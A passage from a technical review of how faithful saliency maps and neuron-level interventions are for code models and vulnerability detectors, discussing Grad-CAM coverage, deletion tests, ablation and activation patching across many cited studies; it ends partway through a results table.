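Robin's faithfulness results are harder to interpret. Given only the ten selected features, the original authorship classifier repeated its prediction for just 14 per cent of programs. A copy trained on such reduced inputs matched the original prediction for 93 per cent. The original classifier's predictions may have changed because so much of the input was missing, which is the objection about holes. Robin's network may also have learned to encode the prediction in its choice of features. It processes the whole program and trains together with the copy, so the copy could learn to infer the prediction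 from that choice even if the original classifier never used those features. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM.

Other studies rewrite code to test the model's behaviour without using a saliency map. In *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, Wang and Wang (2021) describe a method that code2vec correctly named `factorial`. Changing `n * f(n-1)` to `f(n-1) * n` made the model predict an unrelated name with higher confidence. For every method in their test sets that code2vec or code2seq had named correctly, they found a rewrite that altered the prediction with at most two changes to the syntax tree.

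The same models could also make the same prediction after large changes. Wang and Wang kept one or two statements from a method that saves an image to a file and surrounded them with unrelated code, and code2seq still predicted the method's original name. A faithful saliency map for these models should therefore change after some trivial edits and stay much the same after some drastic ones.

In a 2025 experiment, Sharma and colleagues grouped token vectors and found that renaming variables changed the groups. But a model's internals can change without altering its predictions or saliency maps, so this result doesn't show whether renaming affects either one.

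The 2022 study by Rabin and colleagues comes closest to joining the two kinds of test. They renamed variables in the original methods to `var`, one at a time. Across all variables, this changed code2seq's prediction in 93 of 658 cases (14 per cent). When they renamed only variables that had often survived the syntax-guided reduction, the prediction changed in 80 of 211 cases (38 per cent). If those 211 renamings were among the 658, the other 447 changed only 13 predictions (about 3 per cent).

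Every edit in that comparison renames a variable, so the code is left without gaps. The comparison also has a built-in control, because only the choice of variable differs. The same experiment would work for Grad-CAM. An analyst would rename the variables with the highest scores on the map, rename the others separately, and compare how much the class score changes. This would test only the map's scores for names, because renaming can't show whether the model relied on an operator or on the order of two statements.

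## Do the highlights fall on the code that causes the defect?

Deletion tests and rewrites measure whether the highlighted code affected the model. A programmer who gets a vulnerability warning usually wants the map to highlight the line that needs fixing, so several studies compare the highlights with lines known to be faulty. A faithful map can fail this comparison, because the model may have flagged the function for a reason unrelated to the bug.

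### Faulty lines from security patches

Researchers usually identify the faulty lines from the commit that fixed the bug, which records what a programmer deleted and added. Big-Vul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, draws on commits from 348 open-source projects and contains 10,900 vulnerable functions. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats a statement as faulty if the fix deleted or modified it.

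This rule finds nothing in `save_name`, because the patch only adds a line. Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, also accept statements linked to an added line by data or control flow. In `save_name` these include the `strcpy` call, which runs only if the new check passes. One of their examples is a Linux driver that read a message's size from a user program and then read the whole message, though the size could have changed between the two reads. The fix added five lines to compare the two sizes and corrected the size used by a later copy. Counting only deleted or modified lines would mark that copy but miss the double read.

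Commits can also include changes that have nothing to do with security. Chu and colleagues ignored edits to comments and spacing, but renamed variables and tidied loops are hard to filter out automatically. Some functions labelled vulnerable may not be vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that found error rates of 20 to 71 per cent in the vulnerability labels of real-world datasets.

Even with a perfect patch, "the faulty line" can mean two different things. This slightly shortened example comes from SARD, a collection of test programs with known weaknesses:

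```c
1  char *data = new char[50];
2  memset(data, 'A', 50-1);
3  data[50-1] = '\0';
4  char dest[100];
5  memset(dest, 'C', 100-1);
6  dest[100-1] = '\0';
7  memmove(dest, data, strlen(dest)*sizeof(char));
8  printLine(dest);
9  delete [] data;
```

Line 7 copies 99 characters from a buffer that holds only 50. Cheng and colleagues call it the triggering line. The official fix enlarges the buffer, `data`, to 100 characters by changing lines 1 to 3, so those are the fixing lines. Because line 7 is the same in the vulnerable and safe versions, lines 1 to 3 are more useful to a detector that has learned to tell the two apart. A programmer looking for the bug, however, would probably look at line 7 first.

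### Scoring the overlap

If an explanation method highlights lines 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8, its precision is the share of those five lines that are faulty, and its recall is the share of all faulty lines that are among those five.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision for the fixing lines | 2 of 5 highlighted lines | 0.40 |
| Recall for the fixing lines | 2 of 3 fixing lines | 0.67 |
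| F1 score for the fixing lines | 2 × 0.40 × 0.67 / (0.40 + 0.67) | 0.50 |
| Precision for the triggering line | 1 of 5 highlighted lines | 0.20 |
| Recall for the triggering line | 1 of 1 triggering line | 1.00 |

These results are less impressive than they look, because five lines chosen at random from the nine would average 0.56 recall and 0.33 precision for the fixing lines.

Li and colleagues use a more lenient measure, which counts an explanation as correct if it contains any statement related to the fix. In this nine-line example, five lines chosen at random would pass 95 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues report that five-statement lists from their detector, IVDetect, included a relevant statement in 67 per cent of cases. Real functions are often longer than nine lines, so a random choice would probably pass less often on them, but the 67 per cent is hard to judge without knowing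 how much less often.

### Grad-CAM on four graph detectors

Cheng and colleagues measured both recall and the effect on the model for ten explanation methods and seven detectors. Four detectors, DeepWuKong, IVDetect, Reveal and Devign, take programs as graphs. The researchers explained these with Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP and DeepLift, which passes the prediction back through the network relative to a reference input. The other three, VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM, read tokens in order. The researchers explained these with SHAP, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, gradient times input, and a version of DeepLift for sequences.

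The programs came from SARD and Big-Vul. Most detectors had F1 scores above 0.90 on SARD but did much worse on the real code in Big-Vul. Cheng and colleagues explained only vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly flagged.

Their measure of fidelity is a deletion test. If $f(x_i)$ is the probability of "vulnerable" for function $i$, $x_i^*$ is the same function with the highest-scored tokens or nodes masked, and there are $T$ functions, then

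$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[f(x_i) - f(x_i^*)\right]$$

Coverage is recall, the share of the labelled lines that are highlighted, measured separately for triggering and fixing lines. For detectors that read tokens, it is the share of the tokens in those lines. The researchers compared coverage with that of random highlights and with a ceiling, which is the coverage if every highlighted token or node were in a labelled line. The ceiling can be below 100% because, for example, seven highlighted tokens can't cover a labelled line of twenty tokens.

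On SARD, Grad-CAM covered the triggering lines better than the other four graph methods, which mostly did worse than random choices. Its coverage peaked at about 80 per cent on DeepWuKong and was lower on Reveal. When explaining DeepWuKong, it covered far fewer of the fixing lines than DeepLift and GNN-LRP did. On Big-Vul, all five methods covered fewer fixing lines than random choices did for both Reveal and Devign.

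The code that causes a defect can be a single line. In a function from the file-transfer program curl, the fix changed `len -= cut;` to `len -= cut + 1;`. Reveal correctly flagged the function, but none of the five methods highlighted that line.

An explainer could have high fidelity but low coverage. DeepLift had the highest fidelity on DeepWuKong and Reveal but covered fewer triggering lines than random choices did. Fidelity and coverage also differed widely for sequence detectors. On SARD, the seven tokens that LIME ranked highest strongly affected SySeVR's prediction, but most were not part of the fix. Masking them lowered the detector's probability of "vulnerable" by an average of 0.86, yet they covered only 21 per cent of the tokens in the fixing lines, compared with 15 per cent for random tokens and a possible maximum of 86 per cent.

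### Retraining on nearly identical pairs

Cheng and colleagues then tried to change what the detectors relied on. They selected pairs of vulnerable and fixed SARD functions with the same number of lines, so that the two versions differed mainly in the fixing lines. They retrained the detectors on these pairs and kept only the detectors and weakness types whose accuracy stayed about the same. If a retrained detector relies more on the fixing lines, a faithful map should highlight them more.

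The table gives results for the seven highest-scored nodes, before and after retraining.

| Detector | Method | Fidelity | Triggering lines covered | Fixing lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Grad-CAM | 0.45 → 0.21 | 61% → 40% | 40% → 68% |
| Reveal | DeepLift | 0.74 → 0.51 | 75% → 41% | 73% → 80% |
| IVDetect | Grad-CAM | 0.62 → 0.69 | 71% → 67% | 85% → 89% |
| IVDetect | DeepLift | 0.93 → 0.89 | 14% → 26% | 70% → 58% |

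Grad-CAM's highlights for Reveal moved from the triggering lines to the fixing lines. The programs were the same, so the change in the detector must have caused the shift. This suggests that the detector, rather than the map, caused some of Grad-CAM's earlier misses.

Masking the labelled lines only partly supports the shift in Grad-CAM's highlights. Before retraining, masking the fixing lines lowered Reveal's probability of "vulnerable" by 0.179, and masking the triggering lines lowered it by 0.094. After retraining, the drops were 0.154 and 0.040. The fixing lines went from about twice to about four times as influential as the triggering lines, which matches Grad-CAM's shift. But their own effect shrank slightly, so it doesn't explain the rise of 28 percentage points in coverage.

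Fidelity and coverage of the triggering lines can favour different explanation methods, so neither measure can replace the other. For IVDetect before retraining, DeepLift had a fidelity of 0.93 but covered only 14 per cent of the triggering lines, while Grad-CAM had a fidelity of 0.62 and covered 71 per cent. Grad-CAM would therefore be more useful for finding the dangerous operation, and DeepLift for finding which code affected IVDetect.

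Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, because code unrelated to the vulnerability can change the prediction. This is a good reason not to use fidelity to judge how well a method finds bugs, but it doesn't rule out fidelity as a measure of what affects the model, since a faithful explanation of a detector that relies on irrelevant code should have high fidelity and low coverage. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously test whether the methods explain the detectors' outputs accurately.

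The evidence that irrelevant code matters also needs a baseline. The study masked 100 random sets of one to three tokens or nodes in each function and kept the sets that changed the verdict to "safe". Depending on the detector, 43 to 90 per cent of the kept sets touched no line labelled as triggering or fixing the vulnerability. But most random sets will miss those lines anyway. If a function has 20 nodes and three are labelled, a random pair misses all three 72 per cent of the time. The figures show that masking unlabelled code can change a verdict, but not that the detectors respond to it more than to the vulnerability.

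### Grad-CAM against counterfactual explanations

Chu and colleagues tested Grad-CAM as one of six baselines for their method, CFExplainer, which looks for the smallest set of edges in a code graph whose removal changes the prediction from "vulnerable" to "safe". They trained four types of graph network on Big-Vul to detect vulnerable functions, with statements as nodes and data or control dependencies as edges. The detectors were about 71 to 72 per cent accurate and found only 45 to 53 per cent of the vulnerable functions. Like Cheng and colleagues, they explained only vulnerable functions that the detector had flagged.

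Each method could choose eight edges. The researchers compared the statements at the ends of those edges with the statements that the fix deleted or modified. "Any hit" is the share of explanations that contained at least one of the deleted or modified statements.

| Network | Grad-CAM: any hit | Precision | Recall | CFExplainer: any hit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 44.93% | 12.93% | 27.69% | 61.23% | 13.84% | 42.84% |
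| GGNN | 56.06% | 13.22% | 41.04% | 61.25% | 14.13% | 44.30% |
| GIN | 44.17% | 13.62% | 30.03% | 60.12% | 14.36% | 42.29% |
| GraphConv | 41.88% | 11.73% | 28.91% | 53.75% | 12.77% | 38.36% |

CFExplainer scored higher than Grad-CAM throughout, but their precision was nearly the same. With either method, only about one in eight of the statements shown to a programmer was part of the fix. GNNExplainer came close to CFExplainer on three of the networks and had a slightly higher F1 score on GGNN.

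CFExplainer's higher recall may partly come from showing more statements. Eight edges can touch up to 16 statements, or far fewer if the edges share them. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of how many statements a method listed for each faulty one. On GCN, this is about 2.1 for Grad-CAM and 3.1 for CFExplainer. On GGNN, it is 3.1 for both, and CFExplainer's lead in recall is three percentage points, compared with 15 on GCN. Comparing each method with random sets of the same number of statements would show how much of the lead remains after accounting for that number.

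In one example from the CFExplainer paper, a function in the network tool tcpdump used `strncpy` to copy a name into a buffer without ensuring that the name would fit and end with a zero byte. Grad-CAM's explanation missed both statements responsible for the defect. CFExplainer found small sets of edges that included both statements, and removing those edges changed the model's prediction.

Chu and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's poor results to its gradients, which they say reflect the detector's hidden information more than the actual vulnerability. A faithful explanation of an inaccurate detector should do this, though it would be a weakness in a bug finder. They also ran a deletion test, in which removing the edges CFExplainer selected changed the detector's prediction more often than removing those selected by the other methods. This is expected, because CFExplainer searches for edges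 whose removal changes the prediction.

### A correct prediction with the wrong lines

*Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* reports a similar mismatch in transformers, although it did not test Grad-CAM. The study trained CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small on three datasets each and tested them on Big-Vul.

Its measure, Detection Alignment, takes the strength of each highlight into account. Let $r_l$ be the score of line $l$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $g_l$ be 1 for a faulty line and 0 for any other. The alignment is

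$$\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

Suppose a map of `save_name` gives 1.0 to the line with the function's name, 0.6 to the declaration of `buf`, 0.5 to the `strcpy` line and 0 to the closing brace. If only the `strcpy` line is faulty, the alignment is 0.5 / (1.0 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0) = 0.19.

The models trained on Big-Vul and Devign had alignments between 0.08 and 0.14 with every explanation method the study used. These values are low, but the study has no random baseline to compare them with. A map that gave every line a score of 1 would have an alignment equal to the share of faulty lines, which is 0.10 for a 20-line function with two faulty lines.

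Missed vulnerabilities count as zero, so the measure also depends on how often a detector flags functions as vulnerable. CodeT5 had an F1 score of 0.93 after training on Big-Vul and 0.10 after training on Devign, but the weaker version had the higher alignment with integrated gradients (0.138 against 0.078). Only about one in eighteen test functions was vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would also have an F1 score of about 0.10, and it would never get a zero for a missed vulnerability. The models also processed at most 510 tokens of code, so 426 of the 1,055 vulnerable functions were cut short. No map could highlight a faulty line after the cutoff.

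In one of the study's examples, a version of CodeBERT trained on *Devign* correctly flagged a function called `path_name`, in which a `strcpy` call on line 14 could overflow a buffer. The map, made from attention in the first layer, gave high scores to lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19, but not to line 14. Line 18 contains a call to `memcpy`. The alignment was 0.042.

The study suggests that CodeBERT had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. Among 10,018 vulnerable functions in *Devign*, `memcpy` appears 766 times and `strcpy` only 36 times. The explanation is plausible, but counts from vulnerable functions alone can't establish it. If `memcpy` were just as common in safe functions, its presence wouldn't help the model predict the label. First-layer attention is also weak evidence of what affected the prediction, because eleven more layers follow.

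### What a miss may mean

The `path_name` map may misrepresent what CodeBERT relied on, or it may correctly show that CodeBERT flagged the function for a bad reason. Comparing the map with the faulty line can't show which is true, but removing lines and rerunning the model might. The table gives invented scores for two detectors that flag any function with a score above 1. The map for each detector highlights the `memcpy` line.

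| | Whole function | Without the `strcpy` line | Without the `memcpy` line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that relies on `strcpy` | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Detector that relies on `memcpy` | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Suppose a map highlights a `memcpy` call, but the labelled defect is a `strcpy` call. The overlap score is equally low whether the detector relies on `strcpy` and the map is unfaithful, or the detector relies on `memcpy` and the map faithfully shows a spurious cue. A mistake in the labels would also produce a low score, even if the map and the detector were both right.

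Detectors pick up spurious cues. DeepWuKong replaces variable names with `VAR1`, `VAR2` and so on before analyzing a program. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the same variable sometimes got a different number in the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function. DeepWuKong classified both versions of one such function correctly, but misclassified both after the researchers changed the numbering. A faithful map of that detector might well highlight variable names that no programmer would connect with the bug.

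### Checking whether the bug is still there

*Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to investigate such cues without a saliency map. The paper uses the term signal awareness for whether a model has learned the features that matter for its task, such as the bug itself. The test shrinks a flagged program for as long as the model keeps flagging it, much as SIVAND does, and then checks whether the remaining code still contains the bug.

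One of their small programs writes to position 10 of an array whose last position is 9:

```c
void foo(int a) {
    int b = 10;
    int buf[10];
    a + 3;
    buf[b] = 1;
}
```

Here are two possible results of shrinking it:

| Smallest program still flagged | Is the bug still there? |
|---|---|
| `void foo(int a) {int b = 10; int buf[10]; buf[b] = 1;}` | Yes |
| `void foo(int a) {int buf[10];}` | No |

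Suppose that a map of the original program highlighted only `int buf[10];` and missed the faulty write. If the detector still flags the program after shrinking leaves only the array declaration, it is flagging a program with no bug, and the map may be right about what the detector uses. If the detector stops flagging the program once the write is removed, the map has left out code that the detector seems to need, and the explanation method is more likely to be at fault than the detector.

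Suneja and colleagues describe a vulnerability detector with an F1 score of 97 out of 100 that still flagged a reduced program after the bug was gone.

The test shares SIVAND's limits, since the remaining code is enough to produce the prediction, but the detector may also use other code in the full program. Someone also has to check whether each reduced program still contains the bug, which is much easier for a five-line example than for a function from the Linux kernel.

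Suneja and colleagues also found that training can reduce the problem. They added simplified programs to the training data, keeping only those that compiled and had either the original bug or no bug. This improved signal awareness by up to 4.8 times. Presenting the simpler training programs first improved it by up to 32 per cent. The 4.8-times improvement may have started from a very low level, but it supports Cheng and colleagues' finding, from retraining Reveal, that the training data affect whether a detector relies on the code that matters.

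### What a hit may mean

A highlight on the faulty line is also weak evidence that the detector has recognised the fault. A detector could flag every function containing the word `strcpy`. On the first `save_name`, a faithful map would then highlight only the `strcpy` line. If that is the labelled line, the map's precision and recall are both perfect. But the detector would also flag the patched version, with the same highlight, even though the copy is now safe.

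This objection applies especially to hits on triggering lines, because those lines often appear unchanged in the safe version. Hits on fixing lines are better evidence, since the fix distinguishes the two versions. But a detector can learn to recognise the usual form of a fix without learning why it works.

To test for this, Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged functions for each of the six SARD weakness types and repaired them differently from the official fixes. In the `memmove` example, the official fix enlarges `data` to 100 characters, whereas one of theirs leaves it at 50 and copies only 50 characters. Their fixes used only tokens that already appeared in SARD, so unfamiliar tokens couldn't explain a failure. The detectors correctly classified 10 to 32 per cent of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the official fixes.

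IVDetect did best, at 32 per cent. In the retraining experiment, which used other SARD functions, Grad-CAM's highlights for IVDetect covered 85 per cent of the lines that the official fixes changed, even before retraining. Yet the detector usually failed to recognise a different repair. An analyst who relied on coverage alone would have thought that IVDetect understood the bugs.

A stronger test would combine the saliency map with control pairs like those used to compare neuron activations. If a detector responds to the overflow, its prediction should change only when the overflow appears or disappears.

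### Programmers' eye movements

Highlights could also be compared with where programmers look. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) compared language models that summarise code in English with programmers doing the same task. It used SHAP to estimate which tokens influenced the models' summaries, and eye tracking to measure where the programmers looked. It found no statistically significant relationship between the two.

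This null result has several possible explanations. The models may use different code from people, or SHAP may misidentify the code the models use. Eye movements are an imperfect measure of importance, since a programmer may look at a line for a long time only because it is hard to read. The study may also have missed a real relationship, especially if it is weak.

The result therefore doesn't show that SHAP is unfaithful, and it has even less bearing on Grad-CAM, which the study didn't test. A close match wouldn't have shown that SHAP is faithful either, because a method could match programmers' eye movements very well by highlighting the code they usually look at, without running the model at all.

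## Do the neurons that differ cause the prediction?

An activation difference is only a correlation. In the earlier four-neuron example, the neuron with the largest raw difference had an output weight of zero, so it had no effect on the prediction. To test whether a neuron affects the prediction, researchers change its value while the model runs, keep the input program the same, and check whether the output changes.

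### Ablation and patching on `save_name`

Suppose a detector flags any function that scores above 1, and it gives the vulnerable version of `save_name` a score of 2.1 and the patched version 0.5. At the `strcpy` token, neuron 17's activation is 0.9 in the vulnerable version and 0.2 in the patched one.

Ablation removes the neuron's contribution:

1. Run the detector on the vulnerable function and record the score, 2.1.
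2. Run it again, and set neuron 17 to zero or to its average value at every token as soon as the network has computed it.
3. Let the later layers continue from the altered value, and record the new score.

If the score falls to 0.8, the detector no longer flags the function, so this verdict depended on neuron 17.

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another:

1. Run the detector on the vulnerable function and save neuron 17's activation at `strcpy`, 0.9.
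2. Run it on the patched function, and replace the 0.2 at `strcpy` with 0.9.
3. Let the later layers finish, and record the new score.

If the score rises from 0.5 to 1.3, the detector now flags the safe function. Researchers often express the change as a share of the gap between the two normal scores:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1.3 - 0.5}{2.1 - 0.5} = 0.5$$

Copying one number at one token has therefore closed half the gap.

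Patching is most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning. The two versions of `save_name` are a poor pair because `strcpy` is token 15 in one and token 29 in the other. A better partner for the patched function is the same function with `>=` changed to `<` in the length check. The changed function is vulnerable because it returns when the name fits and copies the name when it doesn't. Both functions have 36 tokens and differ in only one.

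### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Copying a neuron's value from the vulnerable run into the safe run tests whether that value is sufficient for a "vulnerable" prediction. Copying the safe run's value into the vulnerable run tests whether the original value is necessary. The table shows the results of both tests for neuron A in four hypothetical detectors, which flag a function as vulnerable if its score is above 1. Neurons A and B are both 1 for the vulnerable function and 0 for the safe one.

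| Score | Safe function with A set to 1 | Vulnerable function with A set to 0 | Neuron A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × A | 2 | 0 | Sufficient and necessary |
| 2 × the larger of A and B | 2 | 2 | Sufficient only |
| 2 × A × B | 0 | 0 | Necessary only |
| 2 × B | 0 | 2 | Neither |

Neuron A has the same activation difference in all four detectors. "Sufficient" and "necessary" apply only to this pair of functions, and only when the rest of the network is unchanged. In the detector that takes the larger of the two neurons' values, ablating A or B alone doesn't change the score, but ablating both lowers it to 0.

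*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applied both tests to groups of neurons that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. It copied the activations of 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 neurons, or of a full set of 53 to 92, and compared the results with those from random groups of the same size. It repeated the copying with 20 random pairings of texts so that the result didn't depend on a single pairing. The measured output came from a probe trained on BERT's activations, so the experiment tests what the probe uses. To test what a vulnerability detector uses, a study with the same design would have to measure the detector's own prediction.

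### Interventions that mislead

A neuron can matter even if ablating it has no effect, because other neurons may compensate. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies why models that read text and images refuse harmful requests. It looks for backup neurons by repeating its search after finding a first set. Ablating groups of neurons in a code detector could also expose backups, although the number of possible groups grows very quickly.

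An ablation can also have a large effect for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 3.1 on vulnerable functions, 2.9 on safe ones and 3.0 overall. Setting it to zero changes it by 3.1 on a typical vulnerable function, more than fifteen times the difference between the groups, and gives later layers a value they may never have received in training. Setting it to the overall average changes it by only 0.1. The study of refusals used averages over safe requests for this reason, and the activation vectors kept over 99.5 per cent of their length on average after the replacement.

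Patched values come from real runs, but *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that they may be incompatible with the rest of the run they are copied into. It recommends combining patching with ablation, tests on examples not used to find the neurons, and control patches of unrelated states.

Intervening on random neurons shows how much damage any intervention of the same size would do. The study of refusals drew 300 control neurons, distributed across layers in the same proportions as its candidates. Control neurons should also have activations similar to those of the candidates. Zeroing a neuron whose activation is already 0.01 hardly changes anything, so a random group of mostly inactive neurons would make almost any selected group look important.

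Researchers also need to test the model on unrelated tasks. If ablating 20 neurons halves the number of vulnerabilities a model finds but also leaves it unable to tell C from Python, those neurons may help it process code in general.

### Twenty neurons in Gemma-2-2b

Al Atiiq and colleagues ablated the 20 neurons in layer 7 of Gemma-2-2b with the largest positive differences in mean activation between vulnerable and safe functions. They tested only functions that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100 per cent.

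| Ablated part | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons in layer 7, set to zero | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0, set to zero | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| All of layer 7, set to its average | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| All of layer 11, set to its average | 6.0% | 64.9% |

The 20 neurons make up less than 0.2 per cent of their layer, so losing half the correct "vulnerable" verdicts is a striking result. Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that these neurons carry the vulnerability signal, but they report no comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons.

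That comparison matters here because the model seems biased towards predicting "safe". The percentages in the table are consistent with 83 vulnerable functions and 222 safe ones. If those were all the functions it classified correctly, out of 236 of each kind, it missed nearly two thirds of the vulnerable ones. Its "vulnerable" predictions may then be marginal, and many kinds of disturbance would reverse them.

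Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the attention head as one of several "safety detectors", heads that focus more sharply on safe code, and argue that the model answers "vulnerable" when these heads detect nothing. If so, disabling the head should make the model flag more safe functions. With the head disabled, however, the model still classified 95.1 per cent of safe functions correctly and lost over a third of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. The difference in the head's activity may be real, but this result doesn't support the role they give it.

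They also took the average activation vector of safe functions and injected it into runs on vulnerable ones. This changed the verdict in fewer than 20 per cent of cases in layers 0 to 9, and in over 45 per cent at layer 14. Making the model call safe functions vulnerable required a considerably stronger injection. Al Atiiq and colleagues infer that the model forms its judgement around layer 14. Averaging over many functions blurs the details of each one, so the injection could have worked by erasing evidence of a bug without adding evidence of safety.

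### Neurons for five programming languages

Yin and colleagues included a random baseline and used much larger groups of neurons. They studied Llama-3.1-8B (about 1.5 million neurons) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (about 4.8 million) on C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Their score multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the size of its gradient, so it already ranks neurons that are likely to affect the output higher.

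A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its next-highest score. For example, a neuron whose two highest scores are 0.9 for Go and 0.5 for Java is specific to Go. Yin and colleagues then kept the top 1 per cent. In Llama, this left from 315 neurons for Go to 4,656 for Python.

They set each language's neurons to zero and had the models write programs for HumanEval-X, a set of programming problems that exists in several languages. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the model's three attempts passed every test. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each language after zeroing that language's neurons, and after zeroing the same number of random neurons.

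| Language | Llama: normal | Selected | Random | Qwen: normal | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Java | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| JavaScript | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

Ablating the selected neurons harmed performance more than ablating random ones in every case. It also did far more harm than ablating neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' entropy measure, which depends only on how often a neuron is active. Ablating 2,549 "C++ neurons" chosen by that measure lowered Llama's C++ result from 47.6 to 45.9 per cent, whereas ablating 2,290 chosen by the new score lowered it to 6.7 per cent. Neurons can evidently respond selectively to a language and still contribute little to the model's ability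 to write it.

The random neurons matched the selected ones in number but not in activation, so they are a weak control. Results on the other languages are a stronger control. Ablating Llama's Go neurons left its Java result unchanged and lowered its Python result only slightly, but its C++ result fell from 47.6 to 38.4. Ablating its Python neurons lowered its JavaScript result from 40.9 to 9.2, so those neurons are hardly specific to Python. In Qwen, ablating the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript.

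Yin and colleagues also found neurons with high scores in all five languages. Ablating 12,087 of them in Llama reduced every result to zero, and they conclude that these neurons encode constructs common to all programming languages. But ablating the same number of random neurons lowered the results by 54 to 77 per cent, and the model may have scored zero because it could no longer write anything coherent. Testing the ablated model on ordinary English would help to separate these explanations.

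They then used their findings to improve models on three tasks:

- **Writing code.** They fine-tuned only the parts of Llama that contain one language's neurons, and compared this with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices. Training on Python raised the share of Python problems solved from 36 to 46 per cent, against 42 with LoRA. For JavaScript, LoRA did better, with 52 per cent against 44. Results in the other languages fell by 2.6 per cent on average, against 7.0 with LoRA.
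- **Detecting clones.** They compared programs using vectors from the middle layers, where programs that do the same thing have similar vectors even in different languages. The best F1 score was 0.823 for Llama, against 0.684 when they simply asked the model, and about 0.86 against 0.768 for Qwen.
- **Describing code in English.** They adapted Llama's middle and upper layers on Python and Java before training on Ruby. The score for overlap with human descriptions was 16.15 for Ruby, against 14.80 with ordinary LoRA. For PHP, ordinary LoRA did better, with 17.28 against 15.17.

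Only the first of these tasks uses the selected neurons. Fine-tuning an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much the selection contributed.

### Following a misleading comment through a model

Few studies have yet used patching on code models. In a doctoral thesis plan, *From Observation to Explanation*, Rahman (2026) calls causal analysis of these models' internal circuits "virtually absent" from software engineering and reports only preliminary experiments on how models choose between libraries.

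Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of the recent experiments in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each. In one, they changed a comment or name so that it no longer matched the code, for instance by replacing "even" with "odd". In the other, they changed the code but not the comment. Each altered version had the same number of tokens as the original, so every position lined up.

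Four open models of seven or eight billion parameters had to predict each function's output. Their accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when comment and code disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 84.4 per cent to 64.4 per cent with a misleading comment or name, and to 44.4 per cent with altered code. Many wrong answers matched what the comment or name suggested.

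To trace the effect, Abdelsalam and colleagues copied the whole vector at one token and layer from one version's run into the other's, in both directions, and measured recovery. They give the best recovery at three kinds of position:

| Position | Median recovery | Typical layer |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 1.01 | 2 |
| "Carrier" tokens in between | 0.52 | 10 to 11 |
| The last token, which produces the answer | 1.00 | 23 to 26 |

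The first and last rows largely follow from how these models work. At the start of the network, the two runs differ only at the changed token, so copying its vector transfers the entire difference. At the end, the answer depends only on the last token's vector. The main finding is the carriers. For example, in one function that tested whether a number was even, changing "even" to "odd" in the cue affected the answer partly through the `0` in the code. Half of the 720 runs had at most one carrier. The median of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 counted as carriers.

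The researchers found a similar pattern when the models wrote unit tests, where some of the tokens the model had just written also carried the information. They present patching as a way to find where to look and don't claim to have identified the algorithm. Their results show which token and layer carry the information but not which neurons, since a vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers.

Patching can also copy activations between two versions of a model. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) runs an original model and a further-trained version on the same prompt and, for each generated token, replaces the values of chosen neurons in the second with those from the first. The same procedure could test whether the neurons that changed most when CodeBERT was trained to detect vulnerabilities cause its new predictions.

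### Repairing a model by editing one neuron

Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, change a model permanently. Their method, MINT, repairs a code model that has predicted the wrong next token, in three steps:

1. It scores neurons in the feed-forward layers by their contribution to the wrong token, using activations and gradients, and keeps the ten highest.
2. It computes a change to each neuron's weights that pushes the model's internal vector away from the wrong token and towards the right one.
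3. It tries each change, keeps the one that most improves the right token's position, and repeats this until the right token ranks first or it has edited five neurons.

Gu and colleagues tested three models on writing lines of Python, assembly code, and Bash commands. The table gives the percentage of tokens that matched the correct answer before and after repair.

| Model | Python | Assembly | Bash |
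|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 76.2 → 87.0 | 91.3 → 97.4 | 51.3 → 68.9 |
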